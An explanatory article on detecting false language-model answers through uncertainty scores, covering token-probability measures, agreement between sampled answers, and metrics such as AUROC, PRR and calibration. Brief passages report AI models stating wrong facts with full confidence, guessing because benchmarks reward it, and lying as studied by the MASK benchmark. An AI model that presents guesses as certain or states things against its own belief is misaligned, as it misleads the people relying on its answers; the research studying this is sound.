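# Detecting false answers from language models by their uncertainty: token probabilities and repeated sampling compared

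## How an uncertainty score is meant to reveal a false answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer usually can't tell from the text whether it is false. Asking the model how sure it is provides limited help. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot giving a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then rating itself "100% confident".

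Uncertainty estimation gives a question or an answer an *uncertainty score*, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A *token-probability score* uses the probabilities the model assigned while it wrote one answer; the research literature calls these methods information-based. A *consistency score* measures how far several answers to the same question agree in meaning. A *combined score* uses both kinds of information. None of these methods requires looking anything up, so they work even when nobody at hand knows the answer.

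### From probabilities to an answer

The pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe the process, the model takes the question plus whatever it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

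p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The software can always take the most probable token, which gives the same answer to the same question every time. Or it can *sample*, drawing each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs may differ. A setting called *temperature* (T) adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 raises the more probable token to 0.94, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. Close to zero, the software draws the most probable token every time, and repeated answers agree whatever the model has learned. Agreement between samples therefore means little unless one knows the temperature.

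An invented example will serve for the scores themselves. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia five times, at temperature 1, and gets these answers:

| Answer as written | Times drawn | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.40 |
| It is Canberra | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.10 |

"Canberra" consists of two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, so the probability of the whole string is their product, 0.40. "It is Canberra" takes four tokens. The five draws produced four different strings, whose probabilities add up to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 belongs to strings that were not drawn. Three of the five answers were right, in two wordings, and the other two named the wrong city.

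### Why a missing fact should show

Using uncertainty to detect false answers assumes that a model puts most of its probability on a fact it has learned, and spreads the probability over several answers when it hasn't learned the fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early method that compares sampled responses with one another, assumes that these responses are likely to be similar and contain the same facts if the model has trained on the concept, but are likely to diverge and may contradict each other if it is making facts up.

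Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the real date is in autumn. Any one of these answers could pass for knowledge, but their disagreement shows that the model didn't know the date. A birthday can't be inferred from patterns in other data, so a model that never learned it has little reason to favour one day over another.

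*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a lower bound on the error rate for facts of this kind. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text in a suitable sense, the model will invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect a newly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on arithmetic.

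A model in that position could decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Training towards such tests produces a model that guesses in a confident tone, with any doubt present in its probabilities but not in its wording.

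*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the spread of a model's answers should track its accuracy closely. The paper measures confidence by sampling many answers at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where this confidence is 70%. Then it could have predicted its training text better by moving some probability off the favoured answer whenever its confidence was 70%. Training works by finding such improvements, so it should find one this easy. To make the correction, though, the model must in effect be able to predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up at each possible answer.

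Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument, and prove weaker claims for the other two. Their experiments matched the theory's predictions. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, *base models*, which are trained only to predict text and which few members of the public use, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was no longer reliable after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, or when a model reasoned step by step before answering.

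The assumption can also fail outright. *SAC3* (2023), a later detection method, is based on the observation that agreement between samples is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A false answer with a low uncertainty score, called a *confident falsehood*, passes any filter that relies on that score.

### Falsehood, hallucination, uncertainty and lying

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using words such as "false" and "hallucination" as if they meant the same thing. A statement is false when it disagrees with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for language models, uses "hallucination" in a stricter sense, for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the material in the prompt. In its example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo,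 2021. The answer is false, because the Paris games had taken place, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a model asked where they took place according to the document replies "Paris", the reply is true of the world but inconsistent with the prompt.

Others use the word "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination on simple factual questions as one minus the probability of a true answer, so every mistake counts as a hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look only for *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant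 detail such as the random seed changes them. They exclude misconceptions that the model has absorbed from its training data and repeats every time.

Lying involves a third comparison, between what the model states and what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver take it as true. They treat the model's answer to neutral questions as its belief, provided the answer stays the same when they ask several times. If the answers vary, they record "no belief" and don't count the case as a lie. Their scheme therefore rules out lying when the model shows the kind of instability that a consistency score depends on, while a model with a stable belief may repeat the same lie in every sample.

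Uncertainty is a property of the model's distribution over answers and doesn't depend on which answer is true. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that the field has no universally accepted formal definition beyond that. Anyone can compute an uncertainty score without knowing the right answer, but nothing in the score guarantees a connection with truth, so researchers have to establish one by experiment. Most of them test scores against falsehood, by comparing answers with an answer key. Agnimo and colleagues instead tested 46 scores against hallucination and found an association that varied widely and was often weak.

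Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the subject of the question, and more training can't remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of tomorrow's temperature. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better training data can fill. In their example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 as 6 instead of 5.

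Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, is a warning of error. A request to name any city in Australia will produce a wide spread of answers, perhaps all of them correct, and a simple measure of spread can't be used to distinguish that case from ignorance. Spread is the most reliable sign of error on questions with a single right answer, because most of it must then come from missing knowledge.

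### What a score needs from the model

Token-probability scores require the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model do not always release. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call access *black-box* when a user sees only the text, *gray-box* when the user also sees token probabilities, and *white-box* when the model's internal activations are available too. Agnimo and colleagues call both of the last two white-box, so the labels differ between papers. Farquhar and colleagues could not get probabilities for GPT-4 when they ran their experiments, so they instead counted how often each meaning occurred among the samples. This version did about as well as the probability-based one on models where they could run both.

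If a model's weights are open, researchers can compute the token probabilities of an answer after it was generated. Agnimo and colleagues took answers that other researchers had collected, ran each one back through the model that had generated it, and recorded the probability of every token.

Text-only scores work on any chatbot, but they require repeated answers to each question, ten in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. In the Australia example, a user with only the text sees three answers of Canberra, one of Sydney and one of Melbourne. A user who also had probabilities could have stopped after the first "Canberra" and used its probability of 0.40.

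Either kind of score can be question-level or answer-level. A *question-level* score measures uncertainty across the model's whole distribution of answers to a question, so it is the same whether the user was shown "Canberra" or "Sydney". An *answer-level* score measures uncertainty about the specific answer the user was shown, so it can differ between the two.

### Measuring how good a score is

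The simplest use of an uncertainty score is as a filter. The system shows answers that score below a chosen threshold and withholds the rest, usually replacing them with "I do not know." Declining to answer is called *abstention*, whether the model does it or a filter applied after the model. *Coverage* is the share of questions that still get an answer.

If a filter flags 70% of false answers and 25% of true ones, then out of 1,000 answers, 200 of them false, it flags 140 false answers and 200 true ones. Withholding the flagged answers leaves 660, a coverage of 66%. Of these, 60 are false, so the error rate among the answers that users see drops from 20% to 9.1%. However, users also lose 200 true answers, and only 41% of the flagged answers are false. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

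A different threshold would give different figures, so researchers prefer measures that cover all thresholds at once. The most common is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the only score were a flag or no flag, the filter above would flag the wrong answer but not the right one in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of such pairs. In another 40%, it would flag both or neither, and these ties count half, so the AUROC would be 0.525 + 0.20 = 0.725.

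AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Applied to 1,000 answers of which only 20 are false, the same filter flags 14 false answers and 245 true ones. The AUROC is still 0.725, but now about 5% of the flagged answers are false.

The *prediction-rejection ratio*, or *PRR*, asks how much a user gains by rejecting answers in order of uncertainty. One removes the most uncertain answers step by step, plots the accuracy of those that remain against the share removed, and takes the area under the curve. Then one compares that area with two others, for rejection at random and for a perfect rejector that removes every wrong answer first:

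PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means the score does as well as the perfect rejector, 0 means it does no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. For the filter with 200 false answers in 1,000, if flagged answers are rejected first and the order within each group is random, the area is 0.888, compared with 0.800 for random rejection and 0.979 for the perfect rejector. The PRR is therefore 0.49, or about half of the possible gain over random rejection.

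AUROC and PRR depend only on the order in which a score ranks the answers. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence values match the share of answers that are right. Among answers with a confidence of 70%, for example, about 70% should be right. A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a method assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of the 800 true answers and 0.95 to each of the 200 false ones. Every false answer ranks below every true one, so the AUROC is 1, but all the answers with 95% confidence are wrong. A method that assigns 0.80 to all 1,000 answers is perfectly calibrated on this set but doesn't help find the false ones.

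Instruction tuning has been found to damage calibration, but a model's scores can still rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, even when the scores are inaccurate as probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues ran their main question-answering tests entirely on chat and instruction-tuned models and still reached an average AUROC of 0.79. Inaccurate probabilities are also easier to fix than a poor ranking. Given a set of answers already marked right or wrong, one can fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities, a procedure Kang and colleagues call "calibration". A curve that rises steadily keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot fix a score that ranks them badly. The curve is necessary for a product that tells its users an answer is "90% likely to be correct", but not for someone who has time to check the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers by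 hand.

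## Scores computed from token probabilities

A language model computes token probabilities as it generates text, so a score based on them needs only one answer and, in its simplest forms, almost no extra computation. These scores differ in which probabilities they use and how they combine them into one number.

In the Australia example, suppose the tokens of each one-word answer are an opening space, with a probability of 0.8, and the name of the city. The tokens of "It is Canberra" are "It", "is", a space and "Canberra".

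| Answer | Token probabilities | Whole string | −log p (nats) | −log p per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Sydney | 0.8, 0.375 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.8, 0.125 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| It is Canberra | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

### The basic scores

*Sequence probability* turns the probability of the whole answer into an uncertainty score by taking its negative logarithm:

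sequence probability score = −log p(answer | question) = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …]

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The score is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as the probability falls. Papers often call it "maximum sequence probability", a confusing name because a high value means a low probability.

*Perplexity* corrects for the number of tokens, T:

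per-token score = −(1/T) × log p(answer | question)

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, but Agnimo and colleagues note that LM-Polygraph, the software library they used, returns the average itself under that name. Both versions rank answers in the same order, so the AUROC and the PRR are the same. The average takes little enough computation to use during training. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights training updates by it because the probabilities are already computed when the answers are generated.

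*Mean token entropy* also takes account of the tokens the model could have written and didn't. The entropy at one position is

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The score is the average of H over the positions in the answer. In the example, if "It" has the remaining 0.2 at the first position, the entropy there is 0.50 nats. At the next position, the three cities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which gives 0.97, so the mean is 0.74. "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" all get this score because the probabilities at both positions are the same whichever city the model writes. Mean token entropy can show that the model is uncertain about the question, but here, unlike sequence probability, it can't separate the right answer from the wrong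 ones.

Agnimo and colleagues also tested three scores related to this one, called self-certainty, Rényi divergence and Fisher–Rao distance. Each measures how far the distribution at a position is from one that gives every token the same probability.

An answer can be probable simply because it consists of common words. *Pointwise mutual information* allows for this by comparing the answer's probability with the probability the model gives the same text when the question is removed:

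mutual information score = −(1/T) × [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)]

Suppose that without the question the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001 and "Sydney", which appears in more text, 0.004. The question makes "Canberra" 400 times more probable and "Sydney" 75 times more probable. Their scores are −3.00 and −2.16, so "Canberra", with the lower score, counts as more certain. But the subtraction also favours rare words. If a little-known town, also two tokens long, has a probability of 0.01 after the question and one in a million without it, the question has made it 10,000 times more probable. It scores −4.61 and ranks as more certain than "Canberra". A variant makes the correction only at positions where the model is less confident, with entropy above a threshold. Both versions often came near the bottom in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues.

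### Wording and length

Sequence probability measures how likely the model was to write one exact string, but the reader wants to know how likely it was to give that answer in any wording. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" mean the same thing, yet the first scores 0.92 nats and the second 3.00. The longer version scores above both wrong cities, so a filter that withholds high-scoring answers would withhold it before "Melbourne".

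The difference comes from the tokens other than "Canberra", which affect only the phrasing. They add 0.22 nats to the short answer and 2.30 to the long one. The word "Canberra" had a probability of 0.5 in both answers and adds 0.69 nats to each.

The probability of a meaning would be the sum of the probabilities of every way of phrasing it. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that no one can compute this sum from a single answer. The two wordings of Canberra in the example have a total probability of 0.45, which would score 0.80 nats. Semantic entropy and similar methods estimate such totals by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing.

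The other main fault is that the sum depends on the answer's length, since an extra token can increase it but never reduce it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 1.05 nats and a hundred-token answer 10.5, although the model was equally sure at each step. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.105 for both. In the Australia example, this moves "It is Canberra" ahead of "Melbourne", but "Sydney", at 0.60, still looks more certain than "It is Canberra", at 0.75, because the division doesn't correct for the probability that went to other wordings.

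Averaging can also hide one doubtful word in a long answer. If the year in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.1 and the other nineteen tokens have 0.99 each, the average negative log probability is 0.12 nats. A sentence with 0.85 for every token averages 0.16, so it ranks as more doubtful. One remedy is to use only the lowest token probability, which *CoT-UQ* (2025) includes among its baselines alongside the plain mean. The minimum would flag the year, but it would also flag an unusual turn of phrase, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one.

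Whether dividing by length helps depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with each model choosing the most probable token at every step, and measured the PRR over the first half of rejections. On German-to-English translation, dividing by length raised the PRR from 0.400 to 0.525 for Falcon 3 and lowered it from 0.456 to 0.422 for Llama 3.1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it lowered the PRR for all three models, with the largest drop for Mistral, from 0.471 to 0.311. A plausible reason is that a longer solution has more steps that can go wrong, so its length is evidence of error, which the division removes.

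Failing to correct for length can do more damage when probability is used to choose which answer to show. On GSM8K, Falcon 3 got 78% of problems right by taking the most probable token each time, and 31% with one random sample. Keeping the most probable of several samples lowered accuracy to about 21%, while keeping the one with the highest probability per token raised it to 59%. The most probable sample is probably short in most cases, and a short solution is likely to leave out the working.

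Vashurin and colleagues add that a single answer's probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. "Canberra", at 0.40, scores 0.92 nats even if the wrong answer "Sydney" has the other 0.60 and is therefore more likely. It gets the same score if the 0.60 is spread evenly over sixty other towns, although "Canberra" is then forty times as likely as any of them.

### TokenSAR: weighting tokens by relevance

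If most of the unwanted variation comes from words that carry little meaning, one can give those words less weight. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that is asked about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". Only "density" matters to the answer, but "of" contributes an extremely large share of the uncertainty. When they ran OPT-13B, an older open model, on a set of conversational questions, most tokens had little relevance to the meaning, and together those tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty.

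Their *TokenSAR* score takes four steps:

1. Delete one token from the answer and have a separate similarity model rate, from 0 to 1, how close the shortened text is to the original. Repeat this for every token.
2. Subtract each similarity from 1 to get the token's relevance.
3. Divide each relevance by the total, so that the weights sum to one.
4. Multiply each token's −log p by its weight and add up the results.

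Suppose that deleting "Canberra" from "It is Canberra" leaves a similarity of 0.10, deleting "It" or "is" leaves 0.95, and deleting the space changes nothing. The weights are then 0.90 for "Canberra", 0.05 each for "It" and "is", and 0 for the space, and the answer scores 0.74. In the one-word answers, the city name gets all the weight. "Canberra" scores 0.69, "Sydney" 0.98 and "Melbourne" 2.08, so both right answers now score lower than both wrong ones.

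This works only if the similarity model identifies the words that matter. *MARS* (2024), which proposes a rival way of weighting tokens, reports that TokenSAR returns almost uniform weights. In its example, TokenSAR gives low weights to the tokens of "The Burj Khalifa", the phrase that answers the question. If the weights were exactly equal, TokenSAR would be the same as the per-token average.

Duan and colleagues' own results show a small benefit from TokenSAR. Across four chat models and two question sets, with five sampled answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the per-token average, so the weights can't have been uniform throughout. But the unweighted sum reached 0.675, and a gain of 0.003 hardly justifies using the second model that TokenSAR needs. These figures come from 2023-era models, and the researchers marked answers by word overlap with a reference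 answer, which is a rough measure of correctness.

### Claim-conditioned probability: counting only alternatives that change the claim

TokenSAR asks which tokens matter. *Claim-conditioned probability* asks instead which of the alternatives at each position would have changed what the answer claims. If a model hesitates between "is" and "'s", the hesitation has no bearing on truth, whereas hesitation between two cities does. Agnimo and colleagues describe the procedure as LM-Polygraph carries it out:

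1. At each position, take the ten most probable tokens.
2. Compare each alternative with the token in the answer, using an *entailment model*, a separate model that judges whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. Do this in both directions and merge the two verdicts.
3. Discard the neutral alternatives. Divide the probability of the tokens that agree, including the one in the answer, by the probability of those that agree or contradict.
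4. Multiply these fractions across all positions and put a minus sign in front.

In symbols:

fraction at position t = p(agreeing tokens) / [p(agreeing tokens) + p(contradicting tokens)]

score = −(fraction 1 × fraction 2 × … × fraction T)

Scores range from −1 (most certain) to 0 (least certain). In "It is Canberra", if the entailment model judges the alternative to "It" neutral and the alternative to "is", "'s", to mean the same, neither position changes the score. At the last position, the other two cities contradict "Canberra", so the fraction is 0.5 and the score is −0.50. "Canberra" on its own also scores −0.50, so the two wordings now get the same score, each computed from a single answer. "Sydney" scores −0.375 and "Melbourne" −0.125.

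Agnimo and colleagues note that the software compares the tokens as isolated strings, without the rest of the sentence, so the entailment model may have to classify whether one fragment of a surname contradicts another. If the answer was collected by somebody else, it may contain a token that isn't among the ten most probable. The software then uses the top candidate as its point of comparison, and the score at that position no longer concerns the word in the text. The score also still depends on the answer's length because the method multiplies over positions, so a hundred fractions of 0.99 give 0.37.

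Claim-conditioned probability is more complex than plain sequence probability, but the two ranked answers similarly in tests by Agnimo and colleagues. The correlation between the rankings was at least 0.78 on average.

### When every token probability is close to one

All these scores depend on token probabilities differing between right and wrong answers. If the model gives nearly all its probability to each token it writes, whether the answer is right or wrong, the scores *saturate*. For example, a five-token answer in which every token has a probability above 0.999 scores at most 0.005 nats. Weighting or averaging the token probabilities can't add information they don't contain.

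*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports this pattern in four models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Each test had 20 to 50 yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits (0.007 nats) for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets. Mudgal attributes this to short, decisive replies such as "A" or "Yes", in which every token has a probability above 0.999. There are fewer than 35 separate results, because the combinations pair each small model with one or more larger ones and so count some small models two or three times.

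Mudgal's measurements may be unreliable. In the main example, a model answers "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five draws would include three or more other letters only about once in 100 million attempts. Either the entropy figure is wrong or the samples came from a different distribution. Some of the accuracy figures are also odd. One model scored 0% on a set of two-way choices, where guessing should give about 50%, which suggests that the software misread the answers.

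Saturation also matters less for ranking than for thresholds. If wrong answers consistently had token probabilities of 0.9991 and right ones 0.9999, the AUROC would still be 1. Mudgal set each threshold at the average for correct answers among 15 calibration questions, which can't work if the averages round to zero. That doesn't settle whether the small differences contained any information.

### Token confidence in long reasoning

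Many current models write a long *chain of thought*, often thousands of tokens of working, before they state an answer. Scoring only the final answer's tokens risks saturation here too. Once a model has written "so the total is 42" in its working, it mostly just has to copy the number, so "42" will probably get a very high probability whether or not the sum is right. Any uncertainty is more likely to show in the working, at the points where the model chose one step over another.

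A method called DeepConf scores the working. At each position it takes the most probable candidates, twenty in the tests described below, and computes

token confidence = −(1/20) × [log p(candidate 1) + … + log p(candidate 20)]

Here, a high value means high confidence. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other nineteen have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so the negative of the average is large. With only two candidates, an even split gives 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31. DeepConf averages this value over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the chain's score, on the theory that one bad stretch can ruin an argument.

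Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested DeepConf on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model wrote 16 reasoning chains for each of 500 problems: 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. Mallappa compared correct and incorrect chains only within the same problem. DeepConf's score reached an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking shorter chains as more likely to be correct reached 0.715 and 0.636.

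Long chains were more often wrong and had lower minimum confidence. After Mallappa removed the part of the score predictable from length, the AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance. In this experiment, token confidence mostly tracked the length of the chain.

The reason is partly statistical. A longer chain has more windows in which a low average can occur. Confidence also drifts slowly from token to token, so it can stay high or low across a whole window. If it varied independently, averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost eliminate the effect. Mallappa tested this explanation within single chains from MATH500. When the portion examined grew from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144, the lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the same values into random order, it fell by only 0.15.

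A weak signal remained after correcting for length. Confidence fluctuated slightly faster from token to token in incorrect chains, and a score based on this fluctuation alone still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model rechecks its work, and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. Incorrect chains contained more of these words on MATH500 (6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8), but the difference was barely distinguishable from zero.

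These results have a narrow scope. The comparison needs problems with both correct and incorrect chains, and only 31 problems on MATH500 and 96 on GSM8K qualified. Mallappa also notes that DeepConf's published gains came from much larger models on harder problems. Comparing chains within one problem leaves out differences in difficulty between problems, which a filter for false answers could legitimately use, since low confidence throughout the working might still flag a question that is too hard for the model. Mallappa scored whole chains, so the experiment doesn't show whether the final answer's tokens alone would separate right answers from wrong ones. The number of tokens in the working is a simple baseline that a confidence score should have to beat, since anyone who can see the working can count them without access to probabilities.

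### What each score needs

The scores make different demands on whoever supplies the model.

| Score | Probabilities needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Each token in the answer | Almost none |
| Mean token entropy | The whole vocabulary at each position | A sum over the vocabulary |
| Pointwise mutual information | Each token in the answer, with and without the question | One more run of the model over the answer |
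| TokenSAR | Each token in the answer | One similarity comparison per token |
| Claim-conditioned probability | The ten most probable tokens at each position | Up to 18 entailment judgements per token |
| DeepConf's token confidence | The twenty most probable tokens at each position | Almost none |

Sequence probability, perplexity and TokenSAR require only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. If the interface also returns the top twenty candidates for each token, a user can compute claim-conditioned probability and approximate the entropy, as Mudgal did. Pointwise mutual information is the hardest score to get from a commercial service, because the service must accept an answer supplied by the user without its question and return probabilities for that text. Text-only access rules out every score in the table. According to Vashurin and colleagues, such access is quite common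 where a company offers a model through a limited interface.

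## Scores computed from agreement between repeated answers

A user who sees only a model's text can still compute a consistency score from repeated answers. To do this, the user samples M answers to the same question, compares every pair, and reduces the resulting table of similarities to a single number.

### Comparing two answers

The simplest comparison is exact match, which gives a similarity of 1 if two answers are the same string and 0 otherwise. It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but counts "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" as different answers.

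Measures of word overlap can score two answers as partly similar. The *Jaccard coefficient* divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" share one word out of three, a similarity of 0.33. "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney" share two out of four, or 0.50, so the contradictory pair scores higher than the pair that agrees. ROUGE, a family of measures from summarisation research, also relies on shared words and has the same weakness.

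A third option is to convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Paraphrases can score high even if they share no words, but answers on the same subject may also score high when they contradict each other.

An entailment model addresses contradiction directly. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a similarity based on the probability the model gives to "contradiction", averaged over both orders of the pair:

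similarity(A, B) = 1 − ½ × [p(contradiction, A then B) + p(contradiction, B then A)]

This formula counts neutral pairs as agreement. Other methods use the probability of entailment instead, which counts neutral pairs as disagreement. The choice matters most when several different answers can all be true. For example, two correct descriptions of Canberra may mention different things, and only the entailment-based methods would treat that as a sign of error.

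### From a table of similarities to one number

Suppose an entailment model compares the five answers in the Australia example, and its scores are close enough to 1 (same meaning) or 0 (different meaning) to be rounded to those values.

| | Canberra | Canberra | It is Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
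| It is Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The *number of distinct meanings* is 3. This score is easy to understand but ignores how often each meaning occurs. For example, it is 2 whether the model answers Canberra nine times and Sydney once, or gives each answer five times.

The *degree score* does take account of frequency. If each answer is a point in a network, and each similarity is the strength of a link, then a row sum is the point's degree. The degree matrix D has the row sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its trace is the sum of that diagonal:

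U = 1 − trace(D)/M² = 1 − 11/25 = 0.56

When every similarity is 1 or 0, this score is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the five, with replacement, differ in meaning. It is 0.18 if nine answers agree and one differs, and 0.50 if the answers split evenly between two meanings. The Australian score would have risen to 0.72 with exact match and to 0.67 with the Jaccard coefficient, because both measures count some of the difference in wording as disagreement.

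With M samples, the degree score can't exceed 1 − 1/M, which is 0.80 for five samples and 0.95 for twenty, so a threshold chosen for one number of samples may not suit another.

This is a question-level score. An answer-level score uses one row at a time, which gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.40 for each Canberra answer and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 each for Sydney and Melbourne. The average of these five scores is the question-level 0.56.

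Two further scores use the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that describes how a network divides into groups:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

Here W is the table of similarities and I is the identity matrix. Each separate group of answers adds one eigenvalue of zero to L. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the three zeros match the three groups. The *eigenvalue score* adds up 1 − λ over all eigenvalues λ below 1, which gives 3 here. When every similarity is 0 or 1, the score equals the number of distinct meanings. It also has the advantage of working with partial similarities, so two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

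*Eccentricity* measures how far an answer lies from the centre of the samples. The version described in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvectors of L whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold as coordinates for the answers. The score is the squared distance from the displayed answer to the average position of the samples. If the displayed answer is one of the five in the example, each Canberra answer has coordinates (0.58, 0, 0), Sydney has (0, 1, 0) and Melbourne has (0, 0, 1). The average is (0.35, 0.20, 0.20), so Canberra scores 0.13 and the other two cities each score 0.80.

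### The consistency hypothesis

All these scores assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that one can test:

- *Sim-Correct*: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
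- *Sim-Separate*: correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.
- *Sim-Any*: a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

A filter can directly use only Sim-Any, because the other two require knowing which answers are correct. If the model had answered Sydney three times and Canberra twice, Sim-Correct would still hold, since the two Canberra answers match each other and no Sydney answer matches them. But each Sydney answer would agree with half of the other four samples and each Canberra answer with only a quarter, so Sim-Any would fail and the filter would rank the wrong city higher.

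The researchers tested the statements on three question-answering datasets, two summarisation datasets, and three datasets for translating requests into SQL, a database language. They drew 30 answers per item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and compared the answers mainly by Jaccard coefficient. For each statement, they checked whether the similarities involving correct answers had a higher mean than those involving incorrect ones.

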